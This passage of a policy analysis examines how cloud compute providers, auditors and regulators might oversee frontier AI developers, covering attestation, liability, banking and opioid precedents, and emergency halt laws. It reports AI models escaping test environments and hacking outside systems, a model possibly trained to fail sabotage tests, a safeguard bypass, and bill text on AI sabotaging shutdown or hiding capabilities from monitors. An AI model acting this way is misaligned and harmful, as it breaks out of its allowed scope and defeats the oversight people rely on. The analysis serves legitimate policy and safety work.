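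A statute could give auditors the authority they lack, including a right to enter and to see documents. The social ties are harder to fix in such a small field. METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic despite them, which is some evidence that auditors can remain critical, though a for-profit auditor might behave differently. The regulator could assign auditors to developers and pay them from a levy, so that no developer chose or paid its own examiner. Khan suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent with so few laboratories. Industry would resist any of these versions. NetChoice, a trade group, has already objected that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets.

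### Attestation

Attestation is cryptographic proof from hardware that a stated program ran, without disclosure of the customer's code or data. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. Applied to Heron's 60 sabotage tests, attestation would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the processor's signatures.
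2. The start-up loads the test program and Heron's weights into a protected part of the machine. The hardware encrypts the memory there, so that even the provider can't read it. This protection is called confidential computing.
3. The machine computes a hash of the test program and of the low-level software beneath it. The test program computes a hash of the weights.
4. The regulator sends a random number, which prevents the start-up from replaying an old answer.
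5. The machine signs the random number, the hashes and the test results with its secret key.
6. The regulator checks the signature, and compares the program's hash with the hash of the test that it prescribed.

The regulator would then have good evidence that this test ran on these weights and gave this result. The same technique could solve the problem of models changing after approval. The regulator would put the hash of the approved weights on the register, and the provider would host only weights that matched it. Since even the smallest update changes the hash, the start-up would need a quick way to register new versions.

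In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that providers might offer such proofs after more research. Several of the components are now on sale. Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its AI chips with the H100, and it says its Rubin system is the first to extend the protection across a whole rack. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype, Attestable Audits, that ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware. Testing a frontier model is a much bigger job, because the model may work for hours with software tools and across many machines.

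The hardware is also vulnerable to people with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic to a server's memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They recovered signing keys from Intel's protected hardware and used them to forge attestations. They also showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the processor beside the AI chip. A start-up that rents its machines can't easily do this because it has no physical access to them. Google and Meta own their machines, so a regulator that accepted attestations from them would also need inspectors, seals or cameras.

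Even perfect hardware would not guarantee that the test was the right one. The regulator might have prescribed tests that were too easy, or the start-up might have trained Heron to fail them. The start-up could also run the tests 20 times and submit only the best result, unless the machine kept a count. The test environment might also differ from what everyone believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The hashes of the test program and the weights could have been correct in all four cases.

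### Reporting warning signs

A provider can report what it notices and leave the interpretation to the regulator. If outgoing traffic appeared on the cluster that the start-up had declared to be offline, the provider could report it without assessing Heron. Such a warning could reveal problems that a developer misses. Anthropic's first search for incidents, in about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those only in August, while preparing files for METR. If a provider had hosted such a test on a cluster declared to be offline, it might have seen the connection the same day.

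Warning signs are hard to use because there are so many of them. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity, or one incident per 2.3 million flags. Anthropic could have a model review the flags because it had the transcripts, but a provider would have only the traffic and could do little except forward its flags.

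Penalties would affect what a provider reported to the regulator. If the law penalized failures to report but not useless reports, providers would report nearly everything, as banks tend to do with suspicious payments. Without any penalty, a provider might not report its largest customer. A short statutory list of reportable events would reduce both problems. It could include traffic from a cluster declared to be offline, a run that continues past its permit, and weights that don't match the registered hash. Because these are all measurable, the list would help the regulator enforce measurable duties, but it wouldn't help it decide, for example, whether 60 tests were enough.

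### A provider's own experts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already employ people who build and test advanced models, so they could staff a review team internally. A provider that mainly rents out chips, such as CoreWeave, would have to recruit a team, competing with developers, auditors and regulators for the few people qualified to do the work.

The larger obstacle is access. To judge Heron, the team would need its test transcripts, details of its training and probably the model itself, and the start-up would be giving these to a company that sells competing models. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and it would have even more reason to keep that information from Amazon's reviewers. Those reviewers would have a motive to be lenient because Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, but also a motive to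 be harsh because Amazon has its own models. An outsider would struggle to tell which motive had affected a decision.

Different review teams could also reach different verdicts, and a developer with several providers, such as OpenAI, could move its work to whichever was easiest to satisfy. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service without waiting for a law. That seems reasonable for conditions a provider can measure, such as keeping the weights encrypted, but a contract term requiring "adequate evaluations" would raise the same difficulties.

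A workable scheme would probably combine three of the remedies. The regulator would judge safety, using auditors it chose and paid. Attestation would tie its decision to particular model weights, and the provider would report a few listed signs. The provider would not have to guess, but the regulator would still have to act on evidence as uncertain as METR's.

### What the provider adds

If the regulator makes every judgement, the provider may not need to be involved. A provider that only reads a register adds no new information about safety, because the regulator wrote everything on it. The provider's check would also change little for the few large developers that officials can fine directly and that would almost certainly obey a court order.

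The provider does add the power to stop the work. A regulator may need months to impose a fine, and the developer can keep training while it appeals. An injunction works only if the developer obeys it, but a provider can close the account the same day. Heim and colleagues compare providers with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board them for specified violations. A check-in clerk can keep a passenger off the aircraft without any special knowledge of that person.

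The provider's check also covers every large order, including orders from companies that the regulator has never heard of and so can't instruct. The check would also ease a shortage of staff. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the June House draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations. Providers could handle routine refusals but could not replace the experts who decide difficult cases.

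The objection therefore largely succeeds for well-known, obedient developers but fails for unknown or defiant ones. The power to stop work makes correct decisions more effective, but it also makes mistaken ones more harmful. If a regulator had graded Anthropic's February report strictly on its evidence, it could have shut down a model that METR thought very low-risk, and a provider would have carried out that order as promptly as a correct one. There is a good case for automatic refusal when a developer has no licence or the regulator has revoked its permit. When experts are still arguing over a safety case, it makes more sense to let existing work continue under limits until the regulator decides.

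### Who pays when a certificate is wrong

Suppose a licensed auditor certifies Heron, the provider hosts it relying on that certificate, and Heron then disables a hospital network. None of the federal proposals fully settles who should pay. OpenAI's framework rejects a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, but Khan observes that it states this only as a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

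The developer is the natural party to pay first, because it knew the most about Heron and stood to gain from it. But a start-up could go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and even a large company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. In the United States, the victims would probably get nothing from the regulator, because federal law generally bars lawsuits over officials' discretionary decisions.

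The auditor's liability is harder to set. If auditors had to pay for every wrong certificate, few firms would issue any, and insurers would have to price a risk nobody can measure. But auditors would lose little by approving everyone if they never had to pay. The usual compromise is negligence, under which an auditor pays if it did less than a competent auditor would have. That standard works well in accounting, which has detailed rules. In AI safety, a court would have few accepted methods to compare the auditor's work with, and one expert could reasonably call 60 tests thorough while another called them careless.

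A provider's duty could follow European law on medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from industrial silicone, even though the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits or inspect the devices, but must act when it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. This rule fits providers better than AI auditors, who could be held to a stricter duty because they have a right to examine the model. A provider could rely on a valid certificate unless its own records gave it a specific reason for doubt, such as internet traffic from Heron's supposedly offline cluster.

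A provider that was liable for every certified model would have to review the safety cases itself, which it can't do. A provider with complete immunity could ignore the traffic and keep collecting rent. Shielding providers from liability if they check the register correctly and report the listed signs would avoid both problems. This protection should cover a company only as a supplier of compute. When Google hosts its own model, it is also the developer, and a wrong certificate should not excuse it from paying for any harm the model causes.

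## What do past cases of companies policing their customers show?

Egan and Heim modeled their proposed customer checks on those in banking, where American law has required banks to monitor their customers for more than fifty years. Drug wholesalers have had a similar duty since 1971, but they neglected it during the opioid epidemic while earning money from opioid sales. Cloud companies have no comparable legal duty, though they have voluntarily cut off a few prominent customers.

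### Banks

American banks file two main kinds of report on their customers. They must file a currency transaction report on anyone who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whereas filing a suspicious activity report takes judgement. Typically, the bank's software flags something unusual, and an employee looks into it and either closes the alert or files a report. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, but it can keep the account open. The Patriot Act of 2001 later required banks to run customer identification programmes too, according to a proposed rule from FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

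Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. In fiscal 2025, banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

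Nobody knows what share of the suspicious activity reports gets used, because the agencies that read them "largely do not collect such data", according to GAO, Congress's audit office (quoted in American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*). More is known about cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold for these reports dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number filed each year by at least 90 per cent.

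The best-known estimate for suspicious activity reports comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large banks, which together reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, 4 per cent of reports led to one. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

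That understates the reports' value, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025. Of the cases that the tax service's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6 per cent had a report linked to the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent began with one. The reports evidently help investigators more as records to search than as warnings. A compute provider's records could likewise help a regulator that already suspected a developer, even if the provider's warnings were poor.

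### Why penalties produce too many reports

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf*, built a formal model of the flood of reports. In the model, a bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that the government later prosecutes as money laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent one. It therefore reports whenever

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

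Suppose one transfer in 100 is laundering, and the bank can spend $10 to examine a transfer with a method that is right 90 per cent of the time. A report costs $100, and the government discovers 1 per cent of unreported laundering. A transfer that looks suspicious then has an 8.3 per cent chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has about a 0.11 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, but the results follow from the model's logic if the chance of discovery stays fixed.

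| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Examines nothing and reports nothing | No reports |
| $1 million | Reports the 11% of transfers that look suspicious | 8.3% |
| $10 million | Reports every transfer | 1% |

When the fine for failing to report is at its highest, the government learns nothing from a report, because a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than one picked at random. Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones. He also concluded that fines should fall as the harm from laundering rises, because governments investigate serious harm more thoroughly and a bank that fails to report it is already more likely to be caught. Legislators worried about an AI catastrophe would probably do the opposite and set the largest fine they could.

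Takáts cited American data showing that fines and reports had both risen over a decade while prosecutions fell. Other things could have caused that, and later evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Closer supervision can therefore produce useful reports as well as defensive ones, depending largely on what inspectors reward.

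American banks say that their examiners reward paperwork. In *Testimony of John Court* (Court, 2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel told Congress that penalties for accidental omissions encouraged over-reporting. He described a bank that law enforcement had praised for its work on serious cases, while examiners criticised how it documented that work. Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, but the government has accepted part of their complaint. FinCEN said in October 2025 that banks did not have to document each decision not to file a report. In April 2026 it proposed a rule under which regulators could take certain actions against a bank with a properly established anti-money-laundering programme only for the most serious failures in running it (FinCEN, 2026). The rule was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory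 reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also avoid the risk of a fine by closing a customer's account. The U.S. Treasury (2023) calls it de-risking when banks drop or restrict broad categories of customers instead of assessing each one. Small and medium-sized money-transfer businesses, many of which immigrants use to send money home, lose accounts most often, according to a summary of the Treasury's findings by the law firm Orrick (2023). Charities working in dangerous countries are also affected. Thomson Reuters reports that banks told the Treasury they tended to avoid classes of customer that might expose them to action by regulators or the police. Low profits matter too, since a bank has little reason to investigate a customer that earns it almost nothing.

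The damage can spread well beyond the customer, to companies that are not under suspicion. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, in *Broken Relationships*, studied emerging European economies where local banks had lost their correspondent banks, the foreign banks that handle their international payments. Companies that used those local banks exported less, and higher sales at home made up only part of the loss. Their revenue and employment fell, and some others closed.

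The lesson for compute is to penalise a provider for failing to perform a defined check, but to be much more cautious about penalising it for failing to suspect something. A large fine for every unlicensed run a provider missed would encourage it to report every big customer. It might also turn away start-ups with complicated ownership or foreign investors, because checking them would cost more than their business was worth.

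### Opioid distributors

The distributors' duty looked easier to carry out than the banks'. A 1971 regulation requires distributors of controlled drugs to run a system that detects suspicious orders from pharmacies, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). An order counts as suspicious if it is unusually large or frequent, or far from the normal pattern. In 2006 and 2007, the DEA sent letters reminding distributors that they also had to avoid filling such orders. In 2017, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* that a distributor must either refuse a suspicious order or investigate it and dispel the suspicion before shipping.

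A distributor could do most of this from its own sales records, without seeing a prescription or a patient's name. In 2007, McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, had an internal limit of 8,000 hydrocodone pills a month, above which it was supposed to review a pharmacy. Investigators for a House committee found that it shipped an average of 9,650 pills a day that year, 36 times the limit, to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people.

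McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle federal claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. Over the next five years, according to the Justice Department, its Colorado warehouse processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs and reported 16 as suspicious. All 16 related to one episode with a customer it had recently dropped. In 2017 the company paid another $150 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue, and agreed to suspend shipments of controlled drugs from several warehouses.

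The case of Rochester Drug Cooperative, a smaller wholesaler, shows that better detection would not have been enough. Prosecutors said that its staff identified about 8,300 potentially suspicious orders between 2012 and 2016 but reported only four to the DEA. The company did not report the others because it wanted the sales. It admitted the violations in 2019 and paid $20 million. A jury later convicted its former chief executive of drug trafficking conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

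The regulator did badly too. The DEA had a database of shipments from every distributor, but each distributor saw only its own, so a pharmacy could spread its orders among several distributors or replace one that had refused it. It was 2018 before the DEA gave distributors a tool that showed how many others had recently supplied a pharmacy. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA's central file of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because the others sent theirs to field offices.

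The largest penalty against opioid distributors came after most of the harm was done. In 2021, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by states and local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also bars sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders, and sets up an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data. In 2023 the New York Times reported that the settlement's limits on orders were making it hard for pharmacists to get medicines for patients with legitimate prescriptions, much as lawful customers of banks lose their accounts.

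A compute provider would have the same conflict of interest. It might take in $4.8 million a day from 40,000 chips, nearly five times the maximum daily fine in S. 5616. Even after electricity and other costs, it might make more money by paying the fine and keeping the customer. Compliance staff therefore need independence from sales staff, and the penalty for knowingly serving a barred customer has to exceed what the provider earns from that customer.

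This seems to contradict Takáts, who wanted lower fines, but his model concerns an honest bank that is unsure about a transfer, whereas Rochester's managers ignored warnings from their own staff. A law could punish such conduct severely and still be lenient with a provider that made a reasonable mistake about an ambiguous job.

### When cloud companies cut customers off

Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, is the best-known case. From November 2020, Amazon sent Parler a total of 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Amazon could read these without opening any private files because they were posted on a social network. Parler's chief executive told Amazon that the network had a backlog of 26,000 reports of posts that broke its own rules. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it would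 suspend the service the following night, and did so. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The network returned in mid-February with a different host.

Microsoft acted on much simpler information when it cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025. On 22 July, Microsoft suspended the company's email, Teams accounts and access to its own data. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that Microsoft had given no notice. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July.

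The third case concerned how the customer was using the service. In August 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A review Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. He said the investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, not the customer's content. He also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

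| Customer | What the provider acted on | Did it look at customer content? | Time to act | Did service return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | Violent posts and weak moderation | Yes, posts on the network | About seven weeks after its first warnings; about a day after final notice | Not with Amazon; another host after five weeks |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | An entry on the EU sanctions list | No sign that it did | Four days after the listing | Yes, after eight days |
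| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Press reports, then its own business records | No, according to Microsoft | Seven weeks after the reports | No return reported; other services to the ministry continued |

All three suspensions show that a provider can cut off a large customer quickly once it decides to. Amazon and Microsoft each took about seven weeks to act over how a customer was using the service, and in the Israeli case the decisive information came from journalists. Microsoft acted on a sanctions list within days, but the list didn't settle whether an Indian company should lose service because of a European listing. The lesson for compute providers is that they need a clear instruction from a body with authority over the customer. Without one, a provider may act on public pressure or a foreign government's list, then reverse itself when the customer sues.

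Three famous cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Providers close many accounts for spam, fraud or unpaid bills without publicity, and nobody outside hears about cases where a provider investigated a customer and did nothing.

### Where the comparison fails

Frontier compute involves far fewer companies. The newsletter Interconnected, which supported bank-style checks for cloud companies in 2023, contrasted more than 4,000 American banks with "only a handful of clouds" relevant to AI. If providers reported 30 frontier developers every week, the regulator would get only 1,560 reports a year and could read them all. But Takáts's other problem would remain, because the regulator could not tell from reports on every developer which one to inspect.

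Each customer also matters much more to a compute provider than to a bank. A bank loses little when it closes a money-transfer firm's account, whereas a provider that drops a frontier developer may be left with billions of dollars of idle equipment. Providers would probably turn away small customers near the threshold, as the banks did, because they are costly to check and easy to replace, while finding reasons to keep the largest, as the distributors did. Interconnected raised the related concern that the checks would entrench the big cloud companies because new competitors would find them harder to afford.

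A suspended AI developer would also find it harder to switch providers than Parler did. Parler needed web servers, which many companies sell, and it still took five weeks to come back online. A developer that lost 40,000 connected chips might wait months to replace them, so a mistaken suspension would do it more harm.

The greatest difference is that there would be far less agreed evidence for deciding whether a developer had committed a violation, such as failing to test a new model adequately. Money laundering is a crime, and a prosecution can eventually show whether a bank's suspicion was right. Pills are easy to count, but courts have still disagreed about what distributors should have done. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia rejected claims by the city of Huntington and its county against the three big distributors, reasoning that doctors' prescriptions had driven the volume of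 pills. An appeals court revived the case in 2025.

A bank can also check what a customer says about its business against the money passing through its account. But under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, cloud companies would probably have had to rely on customers' own reports of their safety testing and security breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

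One part of the banking system avoids most of these difficulties. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, investigators can send banks the names of people and companies they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records for matches. According to FinCEN, 1,065 requests naming 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches in fiscal 2025. The government decides whom to suspect, and the banks only have to look up the names. A compute provider checking a licence register would do much the same, for far fewer customers.

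## Can a government order a provider to halt a training run in an emergency?

Under a halt order, officials would decide that a training run had to stop, and the provider would find the account and stop it, much as the government names suspects under section 314(a) and banks only search for them. No federal statute provides for such an order, so officials would have to rely on one of three older laws. All three work better against a foreign developer or a finished model than against an American company's training run.

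### The powers already in force

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. If a foreign laboratory were training a dangerous model on rented chips in Virginia, the president could use the act to forbid American companies from dealing with the laboratory, and its provider would have to cut it off immediately. The cloud rules that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 did not go that far, but a new sanctions order could. The act would be much harder to use against an American developer. If the developer had foreign shareholders, the government might argue that the act applies because it covers "any interest", but a court could easily find that the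 threat was domestic.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make American companies fill defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Biden relied on the act when he required reports of large training runs. An administration could perhaps stop a run by placing a priority order for the chips the developer was using. But Congress wrote the act to get things made, and a judge might see an order for chips the Pentagon didn't need as a pretext. The developer could also continue the run with another provider.

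Export controls might let the US government slow a domestic training run, but not halt it. They restrict what leaves the country, including software and technical knowledge, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, so it can act within hours. Such an order could keep a developer's foreign staff away from an unfinished model, which might slow the work considerably. Their American colleagues could lawfully continue, because a training run inside the country exports nothing if only Americans work on it.

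### The June 2026 controls

The Commerce Department used export controls against an American developer in June 2026, ten days after Trump's executive order disclaimed any licensing of new models. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

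According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

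The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Anthropic's models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A compute provider therefore helped carry out the suspension, but at the developer's request.

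The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

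Anthropic had called the directive a misunderstanding from the start. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do everything the Amazon report described. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but it also says that Commerce's own testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On that evidence, the government interrupted a service with hundreds of millions of users over a minor fault, though it may have had reasons it did not share. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the government's standards for judging a model's risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

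Commerce ordered a partial suspension, but Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not tell which ones the order covered. Organisations that the government had approved regained access first, which suggests that a partial suspension is workable when somebody knows who the users are. If the directive had given Anthropic a week to comply, the company might also have been able to keep some American customers connected.

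A halt order to a compute provider could stop more than the training run it targets. Suppose the order covers one run, but the provider can see only that an account is using 100,000 chips. It would have to shut down the whole account, including the developer's other experiments and any services for the public. Customer identification would not prevent this, because it doesn't show which machines a particular run is using. The provider would need a record of those machines before the emergency, perhaps as a condition of the training permit.

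### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second incident followed in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with emergency powers specific to AI. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both incidents and says Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

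The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

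A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $5 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 20 million hours on an H100, or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at 34 per cent utilisation. That is a quarter of the usual 10^26 threshold, but the same money will buy more operations as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year thereafter, so the figures might soon change.

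The bill does not cover a company that only rents out chips. It might cover Amazon or Google when they sell access to a finished model on their clouds, because they are then offering it as a hosted service and may well earn enough from it to qualify.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things on demand: stop a system's inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

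- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last kind is very broad because the bill sets no minimum amount of harm. Examples in the bill include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission. A coding assistant that switched off a safety check to finish a task sooner could therefore give the Secretary grounds for an order.

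Before issuing such an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning is not enough. The required action must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance by an audit, an inspection or a similar check.

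The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a temporary shutdown could continue indefinitely unless the Secretary or a court ended it.

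A company that lacked the required shutdown ability could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine is about four times the daily rent for 40,000 chips, so a developer that expected to have to pay it would be irrational to keep a cluster of that size running in defiance of an order.

### Would the act reach a run in progress?

It probably would not apply to a new developer. A start-up on its first frontier run has no product and no revenue from one, so it meets neither condition until after training.

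An established developer would qualify through the models it already sells. An order "may include" the four listed actions, so it could arguably include others, such as stopping a training run. The bill also lists reducing a system's "compute allocation" among the gradual measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. But the Secretary would still have to find that the unfinished model had already caused an incident. It would not be enough that the run lacked a permit or that experts thought it likely to produce a dangerous model.

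The bill would not let the Secretary give orders to the developer's compute provider either. The Secretary could fine a developer that refused to comply or refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, but the training run would continue until the court acted.

The July incident might also fall outside the bill, because all four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the hack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the sponsors could fairly argue that the term doesn't cover a model inside another company's network. But the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured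 testing".

It is also debatable whether the models pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI had prompted them to hack, though presumably not to hack Hugging Face. One of the models was still unreleased, while the sponsors' announcement refers to "a deployed AI model". The text was drafted on 13 July, ten days before the sponsors introduced it, so the drafters may have chosen the exclusion before they knew about the incident. A short amendment could fix this by counting any intrusion or damage outside the test environment as an incident.

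### Other proposals for emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, in the text the U.S. House of Representatives published in July, covers training much more clearly. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes such as a cyberattack or a weapon.

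An order under section 8 would also bind anyone who knows about it and "acts in concert or participation" with the developer in the forbidden work. Court injunctions bind third parties in much the same way. The bill does not mention compute providers here, so a judge would have to decide whether renting out chips counts as participation. It probably does if the provider has received a copy of the order and keeps the run going. The provider would then face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who violated the order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

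The bill's definitions leave some doubt about whether it covers the early part of a run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. At a constant speed, a 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations passes that threshold on day 18, and until then the developer could argue that no frontier model exists. The bill expressly mentions development, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover the whole run, but they did not say so outright.

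Commerce could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days, after which it could be renewed. As the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes, the section would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another letter like the one in June on those grounds. Trahan's November revision may differ on any of these points.

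Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a suspension and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). According to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026), a district judge in Washington could then order the suspension, and no other agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

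Both reports describe the court's power to block a model's release or use, but they say the ban on action by other officials also covers development. If the text works as they describe, nobody could stop a dangerous training run before the developer began to use the model.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right, since Commerce needed only a letter in June. After that experience, Anthropic had an obvious self-interest in getting a judge involved, but it also had a better reason, which is that a judge would have asked for the evidence that the letter left out. Going to court need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Proving an imminent catastrophe would be harder, as Commerce would have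 to rely on the uncertain evidence that METR's reviewers found difficult to interpret. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but apparently not the part that involves a judge.

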